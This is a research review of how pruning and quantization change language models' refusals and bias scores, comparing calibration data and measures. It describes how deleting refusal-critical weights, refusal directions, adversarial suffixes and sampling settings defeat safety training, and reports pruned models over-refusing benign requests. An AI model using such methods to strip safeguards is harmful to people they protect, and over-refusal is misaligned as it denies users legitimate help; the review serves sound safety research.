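A model can refuse every harmful request and still rely on stereotypes when it answers ordinary ones, so bias needs its own tests. The sample items here follow each test's format but are made up.

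BBQ asks multiple-choice questions in two versions. The ambiguous version might read: "A 75-year-old and a 22-year-old were booking a taxi with an app. Who found the app confusing?" The right answer is that the text doesn't say. The disambiguated version adds that the 22-year-old kept asking for help, so the right answer becomes the 22-year-old, but a biased model may still pick the older person. BBQ reports accuracy and a bias score:

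bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

BBQ's score is 0 if the model's answers fit and contradict stereotypes equally often, and 1 if they always fit. For ambiguous questions, BBQ multiplies the score by the share of wrong answers, so a model that usually picks the correct answer, "can't tell", gets a score near 0.

Low accuracy on BBQ can come from either bias or poor reading. *UniComp* uses only accuracy from BBQ, and one of its pruned models scored 37.33%, not much above the 33% expected from random guessing. A model that guesses at random has a bias score of about 0, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is biased.

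StereoSet offers three ways to complete a sentence. For "The software developer was very ___", they might be "awkward" (the stereotype), "outgoing" (its opposite) and "cloudy" (meaningless). The stereotype score S is the percentage of items where the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, and the ideal is 50. The language score L is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to the meaningless one. A combined score rewards a model for doing well on both:

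combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

CrowS-Pairs compares two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The old man couldn't learn the new software" and "The young man couldn't learn the new software". Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. The ideal is again 50, but CrowS-Pairs has no meaningless option, so it can't distinguish a fair model from one so damaged that it chooses at random. Both tests also rely on the probabilities of fixed sentences, which may not reflect what a chat model would write.

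UnQover uses questions that the text gives no basis for answering, such as "Daniel lives near Maria. Who was a nurse?", and measures how strongly the model prefers each name. Since a model may favour the first name or give the same answer whatever the question, UnQover also swaps the names and includes a version asking who was *not* a nurse. It averages the preference over the two orders and subtracts the preference on the negative question, which leaves the part that depends on the names and the job.

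Open-ended tests measure bias in text the model writes itself. A researcher might have the model continue "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as" many times each, use a classifier to rate how negative or toxic the continuations are, and compare the average ratings for the two groups. This is closer to ordinary use than choosing between fixed sentences, but the results depend on the classifier and on random sampling. If compression makes the model write nonsense and the classifier rates it as neutral for both groups, the compressed model will look less biased than the original.

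### Following each prompt through compression

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests before compression and 80 afterwards:

| | Compressed model refuses | Compressed model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Original answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The ASR is 20% both times, but the model has changed its response to 24 requests, including 12 that it used to refuse. A bias score can also stay the same while the model's answers change, if some become more stereotyped and others less so.

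Xu and colleagues avoid this by comparing how the original and compressed models respond to each prompt. They compress the key-value cache, which holds numbers the model stores for each earlier token as it generates text, and leave the weights unchanged. This type of compression needs no calibration set, so the results can't show how calibration text affects safety. They use 20 or more "calibration prompts" to choose a repair for the damaged model, not to compress it. The same comparison would work just as well for GPTQ or Wanda.

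For each prompt, they generate an answer with the cache at 16 bits and again at each lower precision. They always take the most probable next token, which removes random sampling, and they stop at 256 tokens. WildGuard then labels every answer. Their main measure covers only prompts that the original model refused:

flip rate = (prompts that the original refuses and the compressed model answers) / (prompts that the original refuses)

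The flip rate in the constructed table is 12/80, or 15%. Mistral-7B had nearly the same rate, 15.2%, on AdvBench with a 4-bit cache, although its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Perplexity is therefore a poor substitute for a refusal test.

Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits. The loss is 90.5% under the human labels, which count nonsense as refusal, so nonsense doesn't seem to explain it. This is a little surprising, because the model's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. The human labels cover only 200 answers across four models, which is too few to be conclusive.

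The flip rate counts changes in only one direction, from refusals to answers. It would be 15% in the constructed table whether or not 12 other requests had moved from answers to refusals. Almost any change to a model will flip some borderline prompts, so a study should report flips in both directions. A useful control for calibration data is to compress the same model twice, each time with a different random sample of the same general text. The flips between those two models show how much change to expect by chance.

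### What a fair comparison needs

An experiment on the composition of calibration data should hold the model, the compression settings and the total number of calibration tokens fixed. The test conditions must also match. Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.3% for the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat under ordinary decoding, but between 18.2% and 29.8% when they varied the sampling settings. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, can matter as much. In experiments by Xu and colleagues with a 2-bit cache, a system prompt about safety lowered Mistral-7B's flip rate by 35 points and raised Qwen-2.5-7B's by 10.5.

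The safety test must not include requests from the calibration set. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* splits AdvBench into one part for pruning and another for evaluation. It also removes safety-related prompts from Alpaca, its general text, since leaving them in would make the two calibration sets less distinct. Splitting AdvBench may not be enough, because it repeats some requests in slightly different words, and these near-copies can end up in both parts. Testing on a second list, such as HarmBench, would help show whether any protection extends to unfamiliar requests.

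Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of an ASR of p on n prompts is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 prompts, an ASR of 20% has a standard error of 4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 28%. With all 520 AdvBench prompts, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. The formula behind these figures works badly for very low rates, which is one reason Xu and colleagues' choice of Wilson intervals is useful. Wilson intervals can't extend below zero. At 4 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B lost about 4 of its 484 refusals, or 0.8%, with a Wilson interval of about 0.3% to 2.1%.

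Following each prompt also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two calibration sets give ASRs of 20% and 30% on the same 100 prompts. Treated as separate samples, they differ by 10 points with a standard error of about 6, which could be chance. But suppose the prompts show that 12 changed from refusal to answer and only 2 the other way. The standard error of the difference is then

√(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)² / 100) / 100

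or 3.6 points, and chance becomes a much less likely explanation.

None of these intervals accounts for the random choice of calibration texts. Suppose an engineer draws five calibration sets at random, each with 10% safety examples, and the compressed models have ASRs of 12%, 16%, 20%, 24% and 28%. The average is 20%, and the variation between draws alone gives it a standard error of 2.8 points. A study that made a single draw might have reported 12% or 28%, and testing on thousands more prompts wouldn't have corrected the error.

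The intervals in *UniComp* account only for the choice of test questions. Xu and colleagues got identical results with different random seeds, but they had no calibration set to redraw and did not sample answers randomly. Experiments on refusal need to use several randomly drawn calibration sets, as Williams and Aletras did for general ability, because the effect of a set with only a few safety examples may depend heavily on which ones it includes.

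## Does calibrating on safety examples keep a pruned model refusing?

Pruning with refusals as calibration data goes back to *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). Wei, Huang and colleagues used it to find the weights that a chat model needs for refusing harmful requests and for little else, rather than to make the model smaller. Chhabra and Khalili later used the same kind of data for compression, and it prevented most of the rise in successful jailbreaks. However, their experiment is small, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

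### The weights that refusal needs

Wei and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They built their refusal data from AdvBench, setting aside its first 100 instructions for testing. They gave the other 420 to the 7B model and kept only its refusals, which produced 7,220 request-refusal pairs, about 17 per instruction. For a second version, they cut each refusal down to its opening judgement, such as "I am sorry". Their general data came from Alpaca, after a phrase filter removed anything related to safety.

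Each importance score used 128 pairs from one of these sets. The main results rely on SNIP, a score that multiplies a weight by the gradient of the model's loss on the recorded answer. The size of the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. Wanda scores were also computed, counting only the activations at the answer's tokens. This excludes the end of the prompt, where Chhabra and Khalili later found the refusal direction.

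The weights with the highest refusal scores also mattered for other tasks. Removing them from the 7B model destroyed its refusals, but also cut its average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Wei and colleagues therefore selected weights that ranked in the top 5% for refusal but not in the top 5% for ordinary instructions. Setting these weights to zero, 2.4% of the model's total, raised the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests from 0 to 92%, while accuracy fell only to 0.51. Removing a smaller set, 0.86% of the weights, left accuracy at 0.58 and the ASR on plain requests at 6%, but the ASR was 97% when the requests carried adversarial suffixes (strings of odd characters added to stop a model refusing).

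Newer models may share this weakness. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained four models from three vendors to depend less on such weights by gradually removing them during fine-tuning and teaching the models to refuse without them. The retrained models resisted pruning attacks much better, which suggests that the originals were vulnerable.

This evidence supports one assumption of the main hypothesis, that refusal depends partly on weights that don't rank highest on ordinary text, but it doesn't show that ordinary pruning deletes those weights. In the 5% setting, a weight could rank just below the top 5% for ordinary instructions and still count as critical for safety. Pruning at 50% sparsity with Alpaca as calibration text would keep that weight because it ranks well inside the top half.

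In another experiment, closer to compression, they removed the weights with the *lowest* refusal scores, as a pruning method does when its calibration set contains only refusals. The 7B model's plain ASR stayed near zero up to 55% sparsity, and its resistance to jailbreaks improved slightly. In the 13B model, the same procedure with Wanda scores made attacks on the decoding settings more successful. The only control was random removal, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Alpaca would have done just as well.

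The slight improvement may be unrelated to the refusal data. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) tested Wanda-pruned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and two other models on 2,250 jailbreak prompts. Light pruning made models with enough safety training more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavy pruning made them less resistant. The study measured the effect of sparsity, not of calibration text, but its results suggest that a finding at 50% sparsity may not hold at 20%.

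### Refusals compared with ordinary instructions

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* compares two calibration sets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Chhabra and Khalili removed 50% of each model's weights with Wanda, calibrating once on refused AdvBench requests and once on the filtered Alpaca text. Like Wei and colleagues, they built the refusal set from answers that Llama-2 wrote. Llama-3 was therefore calibrated on another model's refusals, and its own might work better.

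They tested every model on the 100 AdvBench requests they had held back and scored the answers by phrase matching. The table gives the ASR in percent. "Sampled" means they drew five random answers to each request, and "template" means the chat template.

| Model | Version | Adversarial suffix | Plain, no template | Sampled, no template | Sampled, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Original | 9 | 16 | 27.0 | 0.6 |
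| Llama-2 | Wanda, refusals | 13 | 17 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 | Wanda, Alpaca | 24 | 17 | 31.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude pruning | 35 | 60 | 49.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3 | Original | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, refusals | 4 | 1 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3 | Wanda, Alpaca | 13 | 4 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

With adversarial suffixes, calibrating on Alpaca raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 15 points for Llama-2 and 12 for Llama-3. Calibrating on refusals raised it by 4 and 3 points, about three quarters less in each model. Calibrating on refusals also did better on every other test except Llama-2's plain ASR, where the two tied.

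The 16% for the original Llama-2 is probably labelled correctly, even though Chen and colleagues measured 0.3% for the same model on AdvBench. Chhabra and Khalili's "vanilla" test leaves out the chat template, and Llama-2's behaviour as a safe assistant seems to depend on that template. With the template, its ASR was 0.6% even under random sampling. Wei and colleagues use "vanilla" for a test that includes both the template and a system prompt, so the two papers' "vanilla" figures aren't comparable.

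### How much weight the result can bear

Each suffix result is just large enough to distinguish from chance. If we treat the two pruned versions of a model as separate samples of 100 requests, the standard error is 5.4 points for the 11-point difference in Llama-2 and 3.9 points for the 9-point difference in Llama-3. Chance is a less likely explanation because the difference appears in both models. The 4-point rise that remained in Llama-2 after calibration on refusals is smaller than its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals prevent all of the damage or only some.

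The 500 answers in the sampled tests carry much less information than answers to 500 separate requests would, because the five answers to each request tend to agree. Chhabra and Khalili also give one figure per condition, with no spread across different random draws of calibration text. That spread may be large at this sparsity. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that on Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model that reads images and text, safety varied only modestly between random draws at 20% sparsity but much more at 50%.

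Another problem is that Chhabra and Khalili optimised the suffixes against the unpruned models. Wei and colleagues warn that such suffixes may not transfer to a model whose weights have changed, so an attacker who targeted the pruned models directly would probably succeed more often than the table shows. The suffixes could also bias the comparison. If pruning with refusals happens to change the model more in the places that the suffixes exploit, they will fail more often and the model will look safer than it is. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sampled tests use no suffixes and still show differences in the same direction, although smaller ones.

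Both the calibration and test requests come from AdvBench, which contains near-copies of the same requests, so the protection may look broader than it is. Phrase matching is probably a smaller problem. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, a similar classifier agreed with a human labeller on 92% of 240 answers and slightly under-counted refusals. But Chhabra and Khalili didn't test whether calibrating on refusals also made the models refuse harmless requests.

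The experiment also leaves out C4, the usual default, and mixtures of refusals and general text, which an engineer would be more likely to use. C4 might do worse than Alpaca because web text is further from refusals in subject and format than Alpaca's instructions and answers are, but this is a guess.

Calibrating on refusals had some cost in ability. These are the pruned models' scores on five standard tests, in percent:

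| Model | Calibration text | RTE | ARC | BoolQ | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Refusals | 68.5 | 36.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 64.5 | 40.5 | 79.0 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3 | Refusals | 62.5 | 44.5 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3 | Alpaca | 62.5 | 45.0 | 82.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 61.7 |

Calibrating on refusals lowered the average score across five tests by 1.7 points for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Llama-3. Llama-2 lost 4.5 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 3 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It gained 4 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, but RTE has only 277 questions, so that gain could easily be chance. None of the five tests involves writing code or long answers, and earlier experiments on calibration data found much larger losses on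 those tasks than on commonsense questions.

### The refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili also tried to explain *why* pruned models refuse less. For each layer and each token position at the end of the prompt, they computed

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

using 128 requests of each kind. They then selected the vector whose removal from the model's activations did most to stop it refusing. It also had to make the model refuse harmless requests when they added it, and its removal had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests nearly unchanged.

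Every compressed model tested had a refusal direction. Removing it sharply raised the attack success rate, and adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions. Refusal in pruned models therefore still depends on a single direction, even when they refuse less often.

What changed was the direction itself. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The table compares each compressed model's direction with the original's:

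| Model | Compression | Calibration text | Cosine similarity | ASR with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wanda | Refusals | 0.351 | 13% |
| Llama-2 | Wanda | Alpaca | 0.539 | 24% |
| Llama-2 | Magnitude pruning | None | 0.337 | 35% |
| Llama-2 | LLM.int8() | None | 0.996 | not reported |
| Llama-2 | AWQ, 8-bit | The Pile | 0.996 | not reported |
| Llama-3 | Wanda | Refusals | 0.732 | 4% |
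| Llama-3 | Wanda | Alpaca | 0.902 | 13% |
| Llama-3 | LLM.int8() | None | 0.990 | not reported |
| Llama-3 | AWQ, 8-bit | The Pile | 0.994 | not reported |

Their own figures make it hard to accept their conclusion that the shift in direction explains the loss of safety. The directions moved further in the models calibrated on refusals than in those calibrated on Alpaca, yet the models calibrated on refusals were safer in both cases. Llama-2 also has almost the same cosine similarity after magnitude pruning as after Wanda with refusals, but its ASR is 35% after magnitude pruning and 13% after Wanda.

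The method used to select the directions may explain part of the puzzle. The original Llama-2 direction comes from layer 14 at the last token. After pruning with Alpaca, the selected direction comes from layer 14 at the fifth-from-last token, and after pruning with refusals it comes from layer 12 at that same token. In Llama-3, the Alpaca version kept the original layer and position, while the refusal version moved up a layer. Vectors from different layers can point in different directions even in one unpruned model. When several candidates work almost equally well, a small change to the weights could also change which one the procedure selects. A fairer comparison would measure the original and pruned models at the same layer and token, and report how much the direction varies between neighbouring layers before pruning.

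A moderate cosine similarity does not necessarily mean that refusal has broken down. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed refusal directions in an unmodified Gemma-2-9B from 11 sets of prompts. The direction from one set of safety prompts had cosine similarities between 0.55 and 0.89 with the other ten. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vector, which reflects how strongly the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A model could keep refusing after the direction rotates if later layers still respond to it, or stop refusing because the vector has become too short to trigger a refusal, even if its direction is unchanged.

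The suffix problem could connect the two findings. A suffix optimised against the original model presumably works by interfering with how that model refuses, so it might have less effect on a pruned model whose refusal direction has moved. Optimising new suffixes on each pruned model would test this.

The refusal directions in quantized models stayed at the same layer and position, with similarities of at least 0.99 to the originals. Chhabra and Khalili attribute quantized models' more reliable refusals, compared with pruned models, to this stability. But they quantized only to 8 bits, which changes the weights very little. They also measured attack success only in the models whose direction had changed, and rely on earlier studies for the claim that quantized models are safer. AWQ's calibration text was always the Pile, so these results can't show whether safety examples matter for quantization.

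### Newer models and other pruning methods

No replication on a newer model seems to exist, but Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, tested a related idea on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. While the model is running, their method decides which channels to skip. It first records how active each channel is on C4, on harmless prompts and on harmful ones. If a new prompt's activations are closer to the harmful record, the method keeps the channels that were most active on harmful prompts and chooses the remaining channels to keep in the usual way.

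At 30% pruning, Llama-2 refused 57% of prompts from a jailbreak benchmark with this method, 38% with the version that ignores harmful prompts, and 32% with random pruning. For Gemma, the refusal rate was 13% higher in relative terms than with the version that ignores harmful prompts. Models pruned with this method also matched the unpruned model's responses more often (74% against 62% for Llama-2, and 86% against 82% for Qwen), so the gain doesn't seem to come from refusing everything. These match rates come from the paper's table, which differs from its text on a few figures.

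These results fit the hypothesis that activations on harmful prompts reveal channels worth protecting, and extend it to two newer models. But Patel and colleagues changed the method along with the data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the calibration text. The detector and the reserved channels might account for most of the improvement, whereas in Wanda, harmful prompts can only change the scores used to choose which weights to prune.

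SparseGPT is the obvious method to try next, because the choice of calibration text affects general ability more with SparseGPT than with Wanda. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the corrections SparseGPT makes to the weights that remain after pruning. Refusals in the calibration set could therefore also have a larger effect, whether helpful or harmful. A set containing only refusals, for example, might lead to corrections that make the model worse at ordinary requests. No published experiment appears to have tested SparseGPT with refusal data.

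The evidence that safety text matters is stronger when a pruned model is trained further. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* tested a Qwen model that originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. After removing layers, the researchers retrained it on mixtures of text. When the mixture included safety examples, the model returned to its original behaviour, including its over-refusal. Without them, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones. Because the examples were used for training, this result doesn't show that they would also help as calibration text.

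### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

Instead of protecting the weights that refusal needs, a researcher can use labelled data to delete the weights that harmful answers need. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did this with a modified form of Wanda. They collected a model's own safe and unsafe answers, grouped similar ones together and picked 32 of each kind. They then scored every weight on both sets, counting only the answer tokens, and divided one score by the other:

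unsafe ratio = (Wanda score on unsafe answers) / (Wanda score on safe answers)

The size of the weight appears in both scores and cancels out, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, so the ratio mostly measures how much more active a channel is during unsafe answers than during safe ones. The software removes 10% of the weights in one component of the model, recomputes the scores and repeats until at least 3% of all the weights are gone. At each step it compares several sequences of cuts and keeps those that make unsafe answers less likely without making safe ones less likely.

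The table shows each model before and after. It gives unsafe answers as a share of responses to HarmBench, and usefulness as a grade from 1 to 10 assigned by another language model.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.17 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7 → 3.83 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2 → 4.33 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
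| Mistral-Small | 15.8 → 3.83 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.00 → 0.67 | 40.2 → 43.0 | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67 → 1.00 | 42.5 → 65.0 | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, retuned | 20.2 → 3.67 | 43.0 → 24.3 | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The fall in unsafe answers is far too large to be chance, and Si and colleagues found no near-copies of HarmBench prompts among the pruning prompts. But over-refusal rose in six of the seven models, the exception being a version of Llama-3 in which later fine-tuning had damaged the safety training. Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the benign requests, about twice as many as before. Some of the deleted weights evidently helped it answer requests that only look dangerous.

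How they spread the cuts made a large difference. When they removed the same 3% from Mistral-7B evenly and in one pass, unsafe answers fell only to 11.2% and usefulness collapsed to 2.70. Ordinary pruning usually removes an equal share from every layer, so it may not bring the same benefit. These models are also hardly smaller than the originals, since they lost only about 3% of their weights.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed far fewer deletions. They scored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models with a version of SNIP that keeps the sign, which separates weights that promote a harmful answer from those that suppress it. They computed these scores on harmful answers that jailbroken copies of the models gave to AdvBench requests, and spared any weight that ranked high on Alpaca. Deleting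 between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in the Llama model, greatly reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. Deleting the next-ranked weights or a random set of similar size did not. They tested on a different list of harmful requests, which makes it less likely that the method merely fits AdvBench.

The pruned models that Orgad and colleagues tested also over-refuse, for example on harmless questions about money. But increased refusal doesn't fully explain why the models rarely gave harmful answers. Such answers remained rare even when the researchers disabled refusal, and the models often produced incoherent text instead.

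If harmful answers depend on so few weights, and those weights matter little for ordinary instructions, pruning with general text might remove some of them. The pruned model's ASR would then rise with damage to refusal and fall with damage to its ability to give harmful answers. This could be why light pruning sometimes makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks, though nobody seems to have checked which of these weights Wanda removes.

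## Does the choice of calibration text affect refusals in quantized models?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether calibration text affects refusals in quantized models. Such a test would quantize a chat model with GPTQ or AWQ, once with general calibration text and once with some of that text replaced by safety examples, keep everything else fixed, and compare the number of refusals. Some researchers have changed the quantization method instead. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard calibration data but changes what the quantizer minimises, and *Q-realign* (2026) combines quantization with safety repair. The existing evidence on calibration text comes from experiments that vary the text but measure something other than refusal, and from tests of quantizers that use no calibration text.

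### Deciding whether to answer

The closest experiment covers a different reason for declining to answer, which is that the answer isn't in the text provided. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, used SQuAD2, a reading test that includes such questions. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "answerable" and "unanswerable". They quantized eight models to 4 bits with GPTQ, changed only the calibration text, and checked how often each quantized model made the same decision as the original.

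Some of their calibration sets favoured questions on which the original model was undecided. They measured this with

doubt = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. They joined each selected question to the model's own preferred answer, then filled the rest of the set with Wikipedia text and random questions. These are averages over the eight models:

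| Calibration text | Same decision as original | Shift in share judged answerable |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Random questions | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| Mixture, no doubtful questions | 81.0% | 16.0 points |
| Mixture, 50% doubtful questions | 81.4% | 16.0 points |
| Mixture, 75% doubtful questions | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| Doubtful questions only | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

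The choice of calibration text changed agreement by about 10 points, a large effect for 4-bit quantization. Tests of general ability average over many high-confidence decisions, which may be why they had suggested that the text's composition hardly matters at this precision.

Switching from WikiText to random questions produced 8.2 of the 10.5 points gained with the best mixture. If refusals behave similarly, replacing web pages with ordinary chat exchanges might help more than adding refusals to those exchanges. An experiment on refusals would therefore need a third calibration set, made of harmless exchanges in the same chat format, to separate the effect of the format from that of the refusals. A 75% share of doubtful questions did best, but 50% and 100% did about as well as none, so it would be a mistake to treat 75% as a recommended share.

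On six multiple-choice tests in which every question has an answer, the model calibrated on the best mixture for SQuAD2 agreed with the original model 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the model calibrated on the 50% mixture. The model quantized with NF4, which uses no calibration text, agreed 86.4% of the time.

Yang and colleagues explain why quantization can easily change a model's choice between options with similar scores. Let γ be the gap between the scores of the model's first and second choices. If quantization changes every score by less than γ/2, the first choice stays first. If the second choice gains more than γ on the first, it overtakes it. The same reasoning applies when a model chooses between refusing and complying, so quantization should first remove the refusals that scored only slightly higher than complying.

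SQuAD2 is only a rough guide to refusal. A model may use different weights to decline a question that the passage doesn't answer than to decline a dangerous request. These models also only scored two options instead of writing a reply.

*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, described earlier, does measure safety, but it compares C4 with worked mathematics as calibration text, so it can't show what effect calibrating on safety examples would have.

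### Quantizers that use no calibration text

NF4 and LLM.int8() use no calibration text, so its composition can't explain any refusals that a model loses under them.

The study behind the phishing example in the first section, *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, tested both methods on six chat models. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful prompts at 16 bits and again after quantization, always taking the most probable next token. They reported how many decisions changed and how many refusals the model lost. The difference between those two numbers gives the refusals it gained:

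| Model, NF4 | Decisions changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The last column assumes that both reported percentages are shares of all 100 prompts. This is probably right, because every figure is a whole number, which would be unlikely if the losses were shares of only the prompts each model had refused.

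Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 changed its decision on 18 of the 100 prompts, gaining nine refusals and losing nine. Across the six models, NF4 removed 34 refusals and added 46, while LLM.int8() removed 19 and added 24. The study also tested magnitude pruning, another method that uses no calibration text. At 20% sparsity, the models lost 44 refusals and gained 40. Refusals changed in both directions, with little or no net loss, although the paper concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails".

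The lost refusals still matter, because a gained refusal doesn't cancel a lost one for someone worried about a particular kind of request. They are evidence that a model can stop refusing a request even when no calibration text is used. It is less clear how many of the changes are real, because the software checked at most 64 tokens of each answer and counted it as a refusal if they contained any of several words, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". An answer that gave instructions after a warning containing one of these words would have counted as a refusal.

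A second set of results shows even less damage. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, gave six models 313 forbidden requests. At 16 bits, two of the models refused none of the requests in the usual words, which leaves four that can show a loss:

| Model | Refusals, 16-bit | Refusals, LLM.int8() | Refusals, NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 35.1% | 40.3% |
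| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |

Differences this small could be due to chance. A separate classifier didn't find more harmful answers under NF4 in any of the six models either. Prosvirnin and colleagues also examined which words each model was internally closest to producing just before it began its reply. In the three Qwen3 models in the table, NF4 shifted words of compliance towards the harmful requests, so these models may have moved slightly closer to answering, but not far enough to stop refusing on this test.

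Chen and colleagues report much higher attack success rates (ASRs) for methods without calibration text: 19.2% for LLM.int8(), 23.9% for NF4 and 35.2% for FP4, another 4-bit format. But their table omits the model and the decoding settings, and changing those settings alone can raise the ASR of the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.3% to 29.8%. The figures for LLM.int8() and NF4 could therefore mean a large loss of refusals or none. Only FP4's ASR exceeds every baseline in the paper for either model. NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits and no calibration text, yet their ASRs differ by 11.3 points. If the two runs used the same model and settings, this difference means that the spacing of the values a format permits can matter a good deal.

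Some refusals, then, do disappear without any calibration text. These controls don't show how many more a poor choice of text would remove.

### How many refusals do AWQ and GPTQ lose?

The best-known figure for AWQ is misleading. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 42.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits and refer readers to a baseline of 0.3%. The 42.4% comes from a test that varied how randomly the model chose its next token, while the 0.3% comes from ordinary decoding. Another table in the same paper gives matching results:

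| Sampling setting | 16-bit | AWQ, 8-bit | AWQ, 4-bit | Rise at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 7.3 points |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 29.2% | 30.3% | 4.5 points |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 35.9% | 38.2% | 12.1 points |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 34.1% | 35.0% | 16.8 points |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 13.0 points |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% | 17.3 points |

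The uncompressed model already answered 25.1% of the requests with the setting that produced 42.4%, so the rise under the same setting is 17.3 points, not 42.1. This is the largest of the six rises, and the average is 11.8 points. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the 4-bit rises range from 5.7 to 7.5 points.

The average rise at 8 bits is 10.0 points, nearly as much as at 4 bits, which is harder to explain because rounding errors at 8 bits are far smaller. Gemma's results show the same pattern. Something other than rounding may have differed between the 16-bit and AWQ runs. If so, even the corrected figures overstate the effect of quantization.

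Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, covers more formats. The paper tests six models with up to about 7 billion weights, five of them in AWQ and all six in GPTQ, and also in several versions of GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. The number in a GGUF version's name gives its approximate bits per weight. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and a second judge agreed with it on 89.9% of 11,470 labels across the paper's safety tests. The table gives the largest change in refusal rate for any model:

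| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 points |

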